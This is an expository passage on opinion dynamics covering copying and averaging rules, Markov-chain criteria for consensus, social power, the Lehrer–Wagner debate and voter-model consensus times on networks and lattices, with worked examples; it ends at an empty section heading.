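# Opinion Dynamics on Social Networks: When Copying Others Leads to a Shared Decision

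## The copying rule and the ways it can end

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people influence one another's views and how the views of the whole group change as a result. Its models represent a society, a committee or an animal colony as a set of agents, each with an opinion that it revises by a fixed rule after meeting others. Physicists, mathematicians, economists, sociologists and computer scientists all work on these models, often studying nearly the same ones under different names. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025) aimed to clear up this confusion in *Opinion Dynamics*. They consider the field's most studied question to be how long the process takes to settle and what opinions the group holds once it has.

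The agents are the nodes of a network. A link between two agents means that at least one can influence the other. In the simplest case, every agent is linked to every other. More realistic networks have a few agents with very many links, or tight communities with few links between them.

In these models, an opinion is only a position, which an agent can change but cannot give reasons for. It may be one of several options, such as yes or no in a referendum, or one party among five. It may also be a number on a scale. The European Social Survey, for example, asks people to place themselves between 0 and 10 on whether European unification has gone too far or should go further, and theorists often use any number between 0 and 1. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) lists these formats and several more, and notes that traditional models have mostly left out opinions in the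 everyday sense, such as the views a columnist argues for at length.

### The rule

Two quantities determine who influences whom. The influence weight w_ij is the share of agent i's attention that goes to agent j. Each agent's weights sum to 1, and w_ij need not equal w_ji. For example, a junior doctor may give half her attention to a consultant who gives her none. The similarity factor s(x_i, x_j) is the probability that i adopts j's opinion after looking at it, which depends on how similar their opinions are. One step of the general copying rule uses these quantities as follows.

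1. Pick one agent, i, at random from the N agents.
2. Agent i looks at agent j with probability w_ij.
3. Agent i replaces its own opinion x_i with x_j with probability s(x_i, x_j), and otherwise keeps x_i.

The process then repeats. The chance that i takes over j's opinion in one step is therefore (1/N) × w_ij × s(x_i, x_j). Banisch, Lima and Araújo (2011), in *Agent Based Models and Opinion Dynamics as Markov Chains*, analysed a close relative of this rule, in which a pair of agents is drawn at random and the first imitates the second if their opinions are compatible. In that model, two opinions are either compatible or not, whereas the similarity factor s also allows for agents who are reluctant to copy but sometimes do.

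Some familiar models are special cases of this rule. If s equals 1 for every pair of opinions, the rule is the voter model. If s drops to 0 once two opinions are too far apart, the rule is a threshold model. *Limiting behavior for a general class of voter models with confidence threshold* (2014) treats this kind of model in general form. Averaging models keep the weights but change the third step, so that an agent moves to a weighted mean of several opinions.

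The rule updates one agent at a time. Shirzadi and colleagues warn that updating all agents at once instead can change the outcome considerably. This happens in about the smallest case possible, two agents who listen only to each other, one holding A and the other B, with s equal to 1. If they update one at a time, the first to update copies the other, and they agree from then on. If both update at the same moment, they swap opinions at every step and never agree.

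### Why the process is a Markov chain

Call a complete list of who holds which opinion a state of the group. Ten agents with three options have 3^10, or 59,049, possible states, which is a lot but not infinitely many. Copying also spreads opinions without inventing any. So even where opinions are numbers on a continuous scale, a group of N agents can only ever hold the N or fewer numbers it started with, and the list of states stays finite. (Averaging does create new numbers, which is why it needs different mathematics.)

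The group's next state depends only on its present state and the random draws, not on how it got there. A process with this property is a Markov chain. The textbook chapter *Markov Chains* illustrates this with R. A. Howard's image of a frog jumping between lily pads, where the pad it sits on determines the odds for its next jump. In the copying model, each pad is a whole arrangement of opinions. Markov chains can describe many other models too. *Techniques to Understand Computer Simulations* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) recasts ten well-known social simulations as Markov chains, including Schelling's model of residential segregation.

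An absorbing state is one that a process cannot leave. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* sets out three questions about such states: in which one does the process end, with what probability, and after how long? For opinions, the first two questions lead to the exit probability, the chance that everyone ends up holding a given opinion. The third leads to the consensus time, the average time until all agents agree.

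### Three endings

Under the copying rule, a state is absorbing when no possible draw would change anyone's opinion. This happens exactly when, for every i who pays attention to some j, either the two already agree or i has zero probability of adopting j's opinion. Hardin and Lanchier (2019), in *Probability of consensus in spatial opinion models with confidence threshold*, prove this for imitation with a threshold on any finite connected network.

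If the network has no disconnected parts and every linked pair agrees, everyone holds the same opinion. This is consensus, and under pure copying it is final, because copying an opinion one already has changes nothing.

The process can also end in frozen disagreement, where the connected people who still disagree cannot influence each other. For example, the options might be left, centre and right, with neighbouring positions able to persuade each other but left and right unable to. Once no centrists remain, the leftists and rightists can no longer change position. *Dynamics of discrete opinions without compromise* (2011) gives the probability of each outcome for a large, well-mixed group in which the three positions start out equally common: about 54% for a standoff between the extremes, one third for agreement on the centre, and 6.45% for agreement on each extreme. A network in two separate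 pieces can also freeze in disagreement, even if every position can persuade every other.

The remaining possibility is that the group never comes to rest. Let agent 1 hold A and agent 2 hold B, let neither listen to anyone, and let agent 3 divide its attention equally between them. Agent 3 will go on switching between A and B indefinitely. No absorbing state is within reach; the process circulates for ever between two states that differ only in agent 3's current view. The same happens on a larger scale when two closed groups have settled on different opinions and somebody outside listens to both. (A closed group is a set of agents who can all reach one another through influence and whom nobody outside influences.)

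Opinions can also fluctuate forever when agents do something other than copy. In *A model of anonymous influence with anti-conformist agents* (2019), some agents follow what the others say and some go against it. One possible long-run outcome in a very large group is "chaos", in which opinions never converge. Agents who occasionally change their minds spontaneously can also keep a group's opinions changing.

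Under the copying rule, however, opinions cannot fluctuate forever if every link works in both directions. To show this, Hardin and Lanchier consider two linked agents, x and y, who disagree but can still influence each other. With positive probability, the next several draws carry x's opinion to y and to everyone else it can reach through a chain of agents willing to adopt it. The agents in this cluster then all agree, and any neighbour outside it holds an opinion too distant from x's for either side to move. This reduces the number of links across which opinions can still change by at least one, so repeating the process at most once per link brings that number to zero. Every state therefore has a path to a standstill, and a finite process that always has such a path will eventually follow it.

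### When consensus is certain

That last step is the general criterion, and it also applies to consensus. Consensus is certain only if it can be reached from every state the process can enter.

If the group can enter a state from which no sequence of draws leads to agreement, there is a positive probability that it never agrees. Conversely, if a finite group can reach consensus from every state it can enter, then there is a number of steps L and a probability p > 0 such that, from any of these states, the chance of reaching consensus within the next L steps is at least p. The chance of still disagreeing after m such stretches is then at most (1 − p)^m, which shrinks to zero as m grows.

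Cao and Gong (2026) give such a proof in *The incremental voter model*, where agents do not copy opinions outright. Opinions are whole numbers from −k to k. After meeting a persuader, a listener moves up or down by one unit, and the higher the persuader's opinion, the more likely the move is to be upward. The only absorbing states are everyone at −k and everyone at k; even a group in which everyone holds 0 drifts away from agreement. To show that the group must end at one of the extremes, Cao and Gong pick any agent who is not at −k and let that agent persuade each of the others, one unit at a time, up to k. Then one of the others brings the first agent up to k as well. This sequence takes at most 2kN meetings and has a positive probability, so it satisfies the criterion.

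Cao and Gong's proof that a finite group eventually reaches consensus does not show that it will do so within any useful time. For ten agents and k = 1, the proof guarantees only a probability of around 10^−45 of consensus in each run of twenty meetings, though real runs will usually finish far sooner than this bound suggests. Cao and Gong also study the same model in an infinitely large population, where a start that is symmetric around zero leads to a permanent even spread over all the opinions. A very large finite group stays close to that spread for a long time before it reaches consensus. Banisch and colleagues similarly find that, in two-option copying, any finite group reaches consensus with probability 1 and an infinite one with probability 0.

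### Three agents, two opinions

A group of three is small enough to solve completely. Each agent can see the other two, two of them hold A and one holds B, and s equals 1 throughout. At every step an ordered pair of agents is drawn at random, and the first copies the second. In two of the six possible pairs, an A-holder copies the B-holder, so the number of A-holders falls to one. In another two, the B-holder copies an A-holder, and the number rises to three. In the last two, one A-holder copies the other, and the number stays at two. The number of A-holders thus rises, falls or stays the same with probability 1/3 each.

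Consensus on A and consensus on B are both reachable from every mixed state, so by the criterion one of them is certain to come. To find which, write a for the probability that A wins when two agents hold it, and b for the probability when only one does. Looking one step ahead gives

a = 1/3 + a/3 + b/3

b = a/3 + b/3

The second equation gives b = a/2, and substituting this into the first gives a = 2/3, so the majority opinion wins two times in three. In either mixed state, the next draw produces agreement with probability 1/3. The group therefore needs three draws on average, and the chance that it is still split after ten is below 2%.

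Banisch and colleagues show that, in general, an opinion that i of N agents hold at the start wins with probability i/N. Their version also allows an agent to draw itself, which wastes some steps. With three agents, this raises the average wait from 3 draws to 4.5, but an opinion that two of them hold at the start still wins with probability 2/3.

Small changes to the example change how it ends. If holders of A and B never adopt each other's opinions, the group stays in its starting state. If the lone B-holder never copies anyone but the others still copy freely, the group can't reach consensus on A. It can reach consensus on B from any state, so it always ends with everyone holding B.

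### Agreement is not the same as a decision

Three people choosing between A and B would normally vote rather than copy one another until they all agree. If two start with A and one with B, an immediate majority vote always gives A, while copying until everyone agrees has a one in three chance of giving B. The starting opinions are the same in both cases, and the only difference is when the group stops and acts.

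Most real groups decide before everyone agrees. *Majority rule can help solve difficult tasks* notes that majority and plurality voting let human groups decide more efficiently than requiring unanimity. The threshold need not be a majority. *Collective Learning and Optimal Consensus Decisions in Social Animal Groups* gives the example of animals watching for predators, where a few fleeing may be enough to make the rest flee.

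Honeybees provide clear evidence that agreement and a decision to act can each occur without the other. When a swarm needs a new home, its scouts inspect possible sites and advertise them by dancing, and over some hours the dances tend to converge on one site. Seeley and Visscher (2003), in *Choosing a home*, watched four swarms choose between two nest boxes on an island off Maine to test whether this agreement prompts a swarm to prepare to leave. They found that agreement among the dancers was neither necessary nor sufficient for preparations to start. The start of preparations coincided instead with a quorum, a build-up of 10 to 15 or more scouts at one of the boxes. One swarm began preparing twice in a day while its dances were split almost evenly.

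The follow-up experiment in American Scientist's *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (2006) matters because four swarms are a small sample and a coincidence in time might have some other cause. The researchers put five good nest boxes side by side, so that the scouts spread out and a quorum at any one box took longer to form. Swarms took off after 442 minutes on average, compared with 196 minutes with a single box. Consensus still matters, however, because the few swarms that took off with their scouts divided could not fly away and had to settle again.

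Outside the models, "consensus" has a looser meaning. Starnini and colleagues point out that researchers measure societal consensus by whether opinions are similar enough, and that there is no single scale for "enough". A population that is 85% against a proposal and 15% for it has a large majority, but there is less distance between people's opinions in one that is 10% against, 10% for and 80% neutral. Either could count as closer to consensus. In the mathematics that follows, consensus means strictly that every agent holds the same opinion.

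Theorists have given four main answers to the question of when a group reaches agreement. The first is that agents who average the opinions they hear will agree if the pattern of who listens to whom is suitable. The second is that agents who copy one neighbour at a time will drift into agreement by chance, even when nothing favours either opinion. The third, by contrast, is that people whose opinions are too far apart stop influencing each other, which blocks agreement. The fourth is that some people never fully yield, and a group that contains them may never settle.

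## Averaging: agreement follows from who listens to whom

Suppose that people repeatedly move their opinions to a point somewhere between the ones they hear. If at least one person's influence reaches everyone else, they will nearly always end up agreeing, however far apart they start. This result is the theory's strongest reason to expect agreement. Three researchers developed the model behind it, each to address a different problem.

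In 1956, the social psychologist John R. P. French wanted to measure social power, a member's ability to steer a group. He modelled influence as a force. Each opinion a person hears pulls them towards it, more strongly the further away it is, while their present opinion pulls them back. The person moves to the point x where the pulls cancel. If the opinions, including the person's own, are x_1 to x_m and all pull equally hard at equal distances, then (x_1 − x) + … + (x_m − x) = 0, so x is the mean of the opinions.

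French also stated conditions under which a group would agree, but without proofs. The mathematician Frank Harary gave an exact criterion in a chapter of Cartwright's collection *Studies in Social Power* (1959), and he noticed that the calculation was already familiar from Markov chains.

In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot took up a more practical problem: how to combine several experts' probabilities for the outcomes of an uncertain event into a single set. An earlier method defined their consensus as the equilibrium of a betting pool on a horse race, which takes an optimisation to find. DeGroot proposed that each expert should instead move to a weighted average of the opinions of those he or she trusts, and repeat. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017) point out in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* that nobody in this procedure needs to know what the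 whole group thinks.

In the notation of influence weights, agent i's next opinion is

x_i(t+1) = w_i1 x_1(t) + w_i2 x_2(t) + … + w_iN x_N(t)

or, for all agents at once, x(t+1) = Wx(t), where W is the table with w_ij in row i and column j. After t rounds the opinions are W^t x(0). French's agents divide their attention equally among the opinions they hear, including their own, whereas DeGroot allowed any weights. Chance plays no part in either version, and all agents update at the same moment.

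### The exact condition

Proskurnikov and Tempo state that the agents reach consensus from every possible start if and only if the network has a single closed group and that group is aperiodic. Consensus here means that the gap between the highest and lowest opinions shrinks towards zero, though it may never reach it. Harary treated opinions within some small distance of each other as the same.

Every finite network has at least one closed group. If you start from any agent and keep moving to someone the current agent listens to, you eventually reach such a group, a set of agents that you cannot leave.

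A loop is a chain of listening that returns to its starting agent, such as "1 listens to 2, 2 listens to 3, 3 listens to 1", which has length three. A group is periodic if some whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop, and aperiodic otherwise. An agent who gives some weight to its own opinion forms a loop of length one, so a single such agent makes its closed group aperiodic.

Averaging never widens the gap between the highest and lowest opinions, because a mean lies between the numbers that go into it. To see that the gap shrinks to zero, take any agent m in the closed group. Influence from m reaches everyone, and because the group is aperiodic, there is a number of rounds T after which everyone's new opinion includes a share of m's old one. Let δ be the smallest of these shares. Each new opinion is then δ times m's old opinion plus 1 − δ times a weighted average of the old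 opinions. Two such averages can't differ by more than the old gap, so the new gap is at most 1 − δ times the old one. After kT rounds, at most (1 − δ)^k of the original gap is left.

### Two ways to miss it

Suppose agents 1 and 2 average only with each other, and agents 3 and 4 do the same. If the first pair starts at 0 and the second at 1, their opinions never change. A fifth agent who listens to both pairs ends up somewhere between them but can't bring them together, because neither pair listens to the fifth agent. Two closed groups like these can still agree by coincidence. Harary proved that a group in French's model becomes unanimous exactly when all its closed groups settle on the same value, but only having a single closed group guarantees this from every starting point.

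Periodicity causes a different failure, in which opinions never settle. Suppose a manager gives half her attention to each of two assistants and none to her own opinion, while each assistant listens only to her. If she starts at 0 and they start at 1, they swap opinions with her every round, like two agents who copy each other at the same moment. The swapping continues because every loop in the network has even length. If the second assistant listens to the first instead of to the manager, the network has a loop of length two and another of length three, and the three opinions converge even though nobody gives any weight to their own. The original network would also converge if one person kept a little weight on their own opinion. *A Constraint Opinion Model* (2025) gives this as a sufficient condition for groups in which influence connects everyone.

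This second failure is a less serious obstacle than separation into closed groups, because it occurs only when nobody in a closed group gives any weight to their own present opinion and everyone updates at the same time. French's agents always count their own opinion, which is why Harary could prove that their opinions always settle.

### French's three agents

French's simplest interesting case has three agents in a line. The two at the ends hear only themselves and the middle agent, who hears all three. Each agent gives equal weight to every opinion it hears, so the rows of W are (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (0, 1/2, 1/2). Suppose the agents are estimating how many weeks a job will take, and start with estimates of 9, 2 and 2.

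| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 (middle) | Agent 3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 7.00 |
| 1 | 5.50 | 4.33 | 2.00 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 4.92 | 3.94 | 3.17 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 4.43 | 4.01 | 3.56 | 0.88 |

They are heading for 4 weeks, although the plain mean of their estimates is 4.33. The difference comes from social power, the weight of each agent's starting opinion in the final one. Call the three powers p_1, p_2 and p_3. Running one round of averaging first cannot alter where the process ends, so the powers must stay the same when W acts on them. In symbols, p = pW, which gives

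p_1 = p_1/2 + p_2/3

p_3 = p_2/3 + p_3/2

Each end agent therefore has two thirds of the middle agent's power. Since the powers sum to 1, they are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, and the final estimate is (2 × 9 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 2)/7 = 4. If the middle agent had started with 9 and the others with 2, the group would have settled on 5.

Harary found nearly the same figures by hand in 1959. He multiplied such a table by itself until the rows stopped changing, and got .42 for the best-connected member and .29 for each of the others.

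In general, p_j is the sum over all agents i of p_i × w_ij. An agent is powerful if powerful agents listen to it, so one attentive listener may add more to its power than several whom nobody else hears. Agents outside the closed group have no power, because repeated influence from inside eventually wipes out their opinions, however extreme. Where listening is mutual and everyone splits attention equally, power is proportional to the number of opinions an agent hears, including its own, hence the 2, 3 and 2 in the example. The outcome is the plain mean of a closed group's starting opinions only if each member receives as much total attention as it gives, that is, if the columns of W for that group also sum to 1.

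The speed of agreement depends on how fast averaging shrinks differences. In French's example, a round of averaging rescales two patterns of difference without changing their shape. One is (1, 0, −1), in which the end agents differ and the middle agent sits halfway; each round multiplies it by 1/2. The other is (3, −4, 3), in which the middle agent differs from both ends; each round multiplies it by −1/6. These multipliers are eigenvalues of W. The remaining eigenvalue, 1, corresponds to agreement, which averaging doesn't change. Any starting set of opinions is a mixture of agreement and these two patterns. The second pattern soon becomes negligible, so the differences shrink by about half each round.

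For larger groups, the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value after 1, usually written λ_2, plays the same role. The number of rounds needed to cut disagreement to a fraction ε of its original size is roughly ln ε / ln |λ_2|. With λ_2 = 1/2, cutting it to 1% takes about seven rounds. *Binary Decision Process in Pre-Evacuation Behavior* (2025) applies this formula to people deciding when to leave a building, and counts a consensus as effective only if they reach it before the agreed departure time.

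### What the size of a weight changes

Whether the group reaches agreement depends only on which weights are zero, because these determine which chains and loops of influence exist. Harary checked a version of this by letting members differ in how strongly they resist change, and his criterion for unanimity stayed the same. The sizes of the positive weights affect which opinion the group settles on and how long it takes.

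The two separate pairs show how large these effects can be. Suppose everyone weighs self and partner equally, with the first pair starting at 0 and the second at 1. If agent 1 shifts just one percentage point of attention from agent 2 to agent 3, the second pair becomes the only closed group, and all four agents must end at 1. The remaining gap takes about 138 rounds to halve. If agent 1 shifts 25 points instead, all four still end at 1, but the gap halves in between four and five rounds.

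If agent 3 also gives one point of attention to agent 1, all four form one closed group and agree on 0.5. If agent 1 gives two points and agent 3 only one, they agree on about 0.67, because the second pair has about twice the power of the first.

### Is a reasonable person obliged to average?

So far this describes what happens if people average. The philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner went further, claiming that people who respect one another's judgement are rationally required to pool their opinions this way, which would make lasting disagreement among them irrational. The lecture *Is Rational Disagreement Possible?* (2014) illustrates Lehrer's 1976 argument with three colleagues who disagree about whether a conjecture is true. One of them thinks the other two are equally reliable and far better judges than himself, so he gives each of them a weight of 0.45 and himself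 0.1. Their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4 and his is 0.5, so he moves to 0.59.

Lehrer argues that anyone who refuses to move is in effect giving the others a weight of zero, as if there were no chance that they were right. After the first round the colleagues still disagree somewhat and still respect each other, so the same reasoning applies in each later round. The only alternative, in his words, is "individual dogmatism at some stage". He required only a chain of respect linking each member to every other member, not direct respect between all of them. Such chains make the whole community one closed group.

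The argument is weakest in the second round of averaging. Someone who has moved from 0.5 to 0.59 has already given his colleagues' opinions nine tenths of the weight. He may stop there because he thinks he has already taken their views into account, not because he thinks they have no chance of being right. Their new opinions also contain his old one and each other's, so averaging again risks counting the same evidence twice.

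A good reply to this objection interprets the same arithmetic differently. Over two rounds, agent i gives agent j a weight equal to the sum over all k of w_ik × w_kj. This is the average of the weights that agents give j, weighted by how much i trusts each of them. On this reading, the colleagues revise their weights each round in light of what trusted colleagues think of everyone's reliability, then apply the final weights to the original opinions just once. This fits Lehrer and Wagner (1983), who describe an "iterative method for choosing weights". The weakness of the reply is that the same number must now measure both how well a colleague judges the conjecture and how well she judges other judges, and someone who is good at mathematics may be bad at judging other mathematicians.

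Lehrer also needs the weights to stay constant, and justifies this by saying that the members acquire no new information along the way. If the weights change, people may never reach agreement, even if they always give each other some weight. Suppose two people give each other a weight of 1/4 in the first round, 1/8 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, as each grows a little more settled. The gap between their opinions is then multiplied by 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. The product of these factors never falls below 0.288, so more than a quarter of their initial disagreement always remains.

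Whether agents have reason to accept the result also depends on where the weights come from. Hartmann, Martini and Sprenger (2009), in *Consensual decision-making among epistemic peers*, define when agents treat each other as epistemic peers, roughly as equally good judges, and prove that peers should use equal weights. This leaves open how people of unequal ability should choose their weights. Moreover, in French's example every agent treats all the opinions it hears as equally good, yet the middle agent has 1.5 times as much power as either of the others, purely because of its position in the network. If weights reflect who happens to talk to whom, respect for the others' judgement gives no reason to accept the result.

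*Lehrer/wagner consensual probabilities do not adequately summarize the available information* (Baird, 1985) raises the further objection that a probability leaves out much of what somebody knows. Two doctors might both start by thinking a diagnosis as likely as not, then each run a different, independent test and get a result four times as likely if the diagnosis is right as if it is wrong. Each now gives the diagnosis a probability of 80%. Averaging leaves them at 80% whatever weights they use, but combining the two test results gives odds of sixteen to one, or about 94%. If both doctors had read the same test result, 80% would be correct. Averaging gives the same answer in both cases because it uses only the doctors' probabilities, not the evidence behind them.

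Lehrer and Wagner were replying to a 1977 objection by Robert Laddaga, which concerns averaging itself rather than its repetition. Suppose one forecaster gives each of two events a probability of 0.8, another gives each a probability of 0.2, and both regard the events as independent. They put the chance of both events happening at 0.64 and 0.04. Equal averaging gives 0.5 for each event and 0.34 for both, whereas independence would require 0.25. Under the pooled probabilities, one event is evidence for the other, which neither forecaster believes. One can answer that this is correct for somebody unsure which forecaster to trust. If the first event happens, the forecaster who thought it likely gains credibility, and that forecaster also thinks the second event likely.

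These replies justify averaging as a sensible compromise, especially in disputes over something like how to divide a budget, where there is no evidence to pool. They do not show that two informed people who stop short of agreement have made a mistake. The convergence theorem still holds, since it requires only that people keep averaging, for whatever reason.

### Abelson's puzzle

The theorem is so general that it creates a problem. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson studied a version of the model in which opinions move continuously instead of in rounds:

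dx_i/dt = Σ_j a_ij (x_j − x_i)

Here a_ij is the rate at which agent j influences agent i, and each agent's opinion moves towards the others' in proportion to how far away they are. Agents no longer update in simultaneous steps, so the condition about periodic loops is unnecessary. Proskurnikov and Tempo confirm that opinions in this model always settle, and that they reach agreement from every starting point exactly when there is a single closed group.

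Abelson also let the strength of influence depend on the two people's opinions, so that people far apart could move each other less. He believed that they would still reach agreement as long as the influence never fell to zero. Proskurnikov and Tempo point out that this can fail if the strength jumps abruptly as opinions change, but holds if it varies continuously. Giving distant opinions less weight is therefore not enough to preserve disagreement.

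Yet studies of real communities kept finding two lasting camps. Abelson wondered "what on earth one must assume in order to generate the bimodal outcome" that these studies reported. Bramson et al. (2017) quoted his question more than fifty years later, and they count the inability to produce such a split among the failures of simple models. Some researchers changed what they tried to predict. *A formal theory of social power* (1986), which shares its title with French's paper and builds on it, gives a probability that a population, or any part of it, will reach consensus on an issue.

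Even in the averaging model, agreement may take too long to matter. In the example of the two pairs who exchange one percentage point of attention, each pair agrees internally from the start, but the gap between the pairs takes about 458 rounds to fall to 1% of its original size. After twenty rounds, the pairs are still about 0.82 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Real communities with few contacts between them might also be this slow to agree.

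But on this account the camps should always be moving slowly towards each other, so it cannot explain a division that holds steady or widens while the two sides remain in contact. Explaining that requires changing the model so that, for example, people ignore opinions too far from their own, hold on to their initial opinions, or move away from some opinions they encounter.

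## Copying one neighbour: agreement comes by chance

Averaging works only when there are positions between people's opinions. People who disagree about how many weeks a job will take can settle on a number in between, but people choosing between two candidates have no middle option. When the options are separate, the simplest form of influence is to copy someone else's choice. In the voter model, an agent who looks at another always adopts that agent's opinion, however different it is.

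The model began in biology. Clifford and Sudbury (1973), in *A Model for Spatial Conflict*, used it to describe species that invade one another's territory. Holley and Liggett (1975), in *Ergodic Theorems for Weakly Interacting Infinite Systems and the Voter Model*, arrived at it independently. The model has long included influence weights. Durrett (1981), in *An Introduction to Infinite Particle Systems*, describes a large idealised city where each resident is for or against some proposition and gives a certain weight to the opinion of each other resident.

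Each update of one agent is a draw, and N draws make a round, in which each agent updates once on average.

### Nothing pulls, but the process stops

In a group where everyone can see everyone else, n of the N agents hold A and the rest hold B. A gains a supporter when the draw picks a B-holder who then looks at an A-holder, which has probability (N − n)/N × n/(N − 1). A loses a supporter when the draw picks an A-holder who then looks at a B-holder, which has probability n/N × (N − n)/(N − 1). These probabilities are equal, so even if 90% of the group holds A, the next draw is as likely to shrink that majority as to enlarge it. In that case, a B-holder is much more likely than an A-holder to look at someone with the other opinion, but the draw picks B-holders much less often.

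The number of A-holders moves up and down at random, with no tendency to rise or fall on average. Eventually it reaches 0 or N and stays there, because nobody is left with a different opinion to copy. The process is like two gamblers playing a fair game until one of them is broke.

In any finite network with a single closed group, influence from each member of that group reaches everyone. A lucky run of N − 1 draws can therefore spread that member's opinion to all the other agents, nearest first, so by the general criterion these networks are also certain to reach consensus.

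When people copy one at a time, the group does not have to be aperiodic to reach agreement, as it does when everyone averages at once. The manager and her two assistants would therefore soon agree.

### The quantity that stays constant

To find out which opinion wins, write x_i = 1 if agent i holds A and x_i = 0 if it holds B. In one draw, the expected change in x_i is

(1/N) × (w_i1 x_1 + w_i2 x_2 + … + w_iN x_N − x_i)

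The sum is the weighted mean that agent i would move to under averaging, so copying is equivalent to averaging in expectation. With each draw, the probability that an agent holds A moves one Nth of the way towards the weighted mean of the others' probabilities. Sood, Antal and Redner derive this in *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks* (2007) for agents who weight their neighbours equally.

Now add up the opinions, weighting each by its holder's social power:

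M = p_1 x_1 + p_2 x_2 + … + p_N x_N

The expected change in M has two parts. Agents lose their old opinions, which subtracts M/N, and gain new ones, which adds 1/N times the sum of p_i w_ij x_j over all i and j. By the definition of social power, the sum of p_i w_ij over all i is p_j, so the gain is also M/N and cancels the loss. The expected value of M therefore never changes, although M goes up in some runs and down in others.

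M ends at 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins, so its expected final value is the probability that A wins. This must equal M's starting value. An opinion's exit probability is therefore the total social power of the agents who hold it at the start. If everyone starts with a different opinion, each agent's opinion wins with probability equal to that agent's power. In a fully connected group, every agent has power 1/N, so an opinion that i agents hold at the start wins with probability i/N, as Banisch and colleagues found.

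This assumes that all agents update equally often. *The voter model on the hyperbolic graph* (Fernley and Hirsch, 2026) gives the general version, which divides each agent's power by its rate of updating and rescales the results to sum to 1. An agent that updates half as often as the others has twice the power it would otherwise have, relative to them. If agents update at rates exactly proportional to their number of links, having more links gives no advantage.

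### A lottery instead of a compromise

French's three agents in a line had powers 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. The same weights lead to very different endings under the two rules.

| Starting estimates | Averaging ends at | Copying ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 2, 2 | 4 | 9 with probability 2/7, 2 with probability 5/7 |
| 2, 9, 2 | 5 | 9 with probability 3/7, 2 with probability 4/7 |
| 9, 5, 2 | 5.29 | 9 with probability 2/7, 5 with probability 3/7, 2 with probability 2/7 |

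In each row, the mean of the copying outcomes equals the averaging outcome. But copying from 9, 2 and 2 never ends at 4, because nobody started with 4. A researcher who recorded only the mean result over many such groups couldn't tell which rule they followed. The spread of results would reveal the rule, since groups that average from the same start all end at the same value.

Copying is also quick here. With 9, 2 and 2, a draw ends the disagreement only if it picks the end agent holding 9 (probability 1/3) and that agent looks at the middle one (probability 1/2), which gives a chance of 1/6. If the middle agent copies 9 first, the other end agent becomes the odd one out, and the chance is again 1/6. The group therefore needs six draws on average, or two rounds. After two rounds of averaging, a quarter of the original gap remained.

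### Tracing an opinion to its source

Tracing each opinion back to its source is a second way to reach these results, and unlike the first, it explains how long agreement takes. Suppose agent 5's most recent copy was from agent 2 on Tuesday, agent 2's most recent copy before that was from agent 7 on Monday, and agent 7 had copied nobody before then. Then agent 5 holds agent 7's starting opinion, regardless of what the other agents did.

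Durrett describes a diagram in which each agent is a vertical line, time runs upwards, and each act of copying is an arrow from the agent copied to the agent who copies. He compares the arrows to pipes that carry fluid up from the bottom of the diagram, with a dam wherever an agent drops its old opinion. Following the pipes back down shows where an opinion came from.

The path, read downwards, is a random walk. It stays with agent i until i's most recent update and then jumps to agent j with probability w_ij. Two paths that start from different agents move independently until they are at the same agent at the same time. From then on they follow the same path, because that agent had only one opinion at that time. Mathematicians call these coalescing random walks.

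Once all N paths have merged, every agent's opinion traces back to the same agent. Koval, Peres and Trapman (2026), in *Meeting and coalescence times for random walks in the largest component*, use the classical result that if all the starting opinions differ, the time until the paths merge is the consensus time. With only two opinions, consensus can come sooner, since the last few paths may lead back to agents who started with the same opinion.

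In terms of these walks, an agent has social power to the extent that other agents' opinions trace back to it. In the long run, a walk that moves from i to j with probability w_ij spends a share p_j of its time at agent j, because p = pW is also the condition for those shares to be steady. *Voter Model stability with respect to conservative noises* (2025) uses the fact that the winning opinion is the starting opinion of the agent where the last remaining walk ends up.

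### How long it takes

In a fully connected group, the share ρ of agents who hold A moves up by 1/N with probability close to ρ(1 − ρ) per draw, and down with the same probability. Looking one draw ahead, as in the example of three agents, gives an equation for the average consensus time T in rounds:

(ρ(1 − ρ)/N) × T″(ρ) = −1

With T = 0 at both ends, Sood and colleagues solve it to get

T(ρ) = N × [ρ ln(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) ln(1/(1 − ρ))]

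Starting from an even split, a group of N people takes N ln 2 rounds on average to agree, or about 0.69N. If a group of 1,000 starts with one dissenter, the dissenting opinion usually disappears quickly, and the average time to agreement is about eight rounds. In one run in a thousand, the dissenter's opinion spreads to everyone, which takes about 1,000 rounds on average.

When agents see only their nearest neighbours, the time they take to reach consensus depends on the shape of the neighbourhood. Sood and Redner's *Voter Model on Heterogeneous Graphs* lists the known results for regular lattices of N agents, where consensus time grows as N² in one dimension, N ln N in two and N in three or more. For 10,000 agents, leaving out constant factors, that is 100 million rounds on a line, 92,000 on a square grid and 10,000 on a cubic one.

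The backward walks show why, since a random walk needs about L² rounds to get L steps from where it began. On a line, two walks may start a distance of order N apart, so they take about N² rounds to meet. A square grid of N agents is only √N across, so a walk crosses it in about N rounds. But the walk keeps revisiting places and reaches only about one in every ln N of them, so it needs about ln N crossings, or N ln N rounds, before it is likely to meet the other walk. In three dimensions, a walk seldom retraces its steps, so nearly every move is a new chance to find the other walk among N places, which takes about N moves.

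On an infinite lattice, this difference in speed becomes a difference in outcome. Liggett (1997), in *Stochastic Models of Interacting Systems*, explains that two walks on a line or a square grid are certain to meet eventually, so any two given agents become ever more likely to agree. (Both opinions survive, in ever larger patches.) In three dimensions or more, the walks may wander apart and never meet. If each agent starts with A independently with probability u, the chance that two agents disagree then settles at

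2u(1 − u) × (the probability that their walks never meet)

For neighbours on a cubic lattice, that last probability is about 0.66. From an even start, they disagree half the time at first and a third of the time in the long run. Giving each agent a wider range of neighbours does not restore agreement. Liggett notes that the dimension of the lattice determines whether agents reach agreement, however far each agent can see. Clifford and Sudbury had already noted the contrast in 1973.

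### When some agents have many more links

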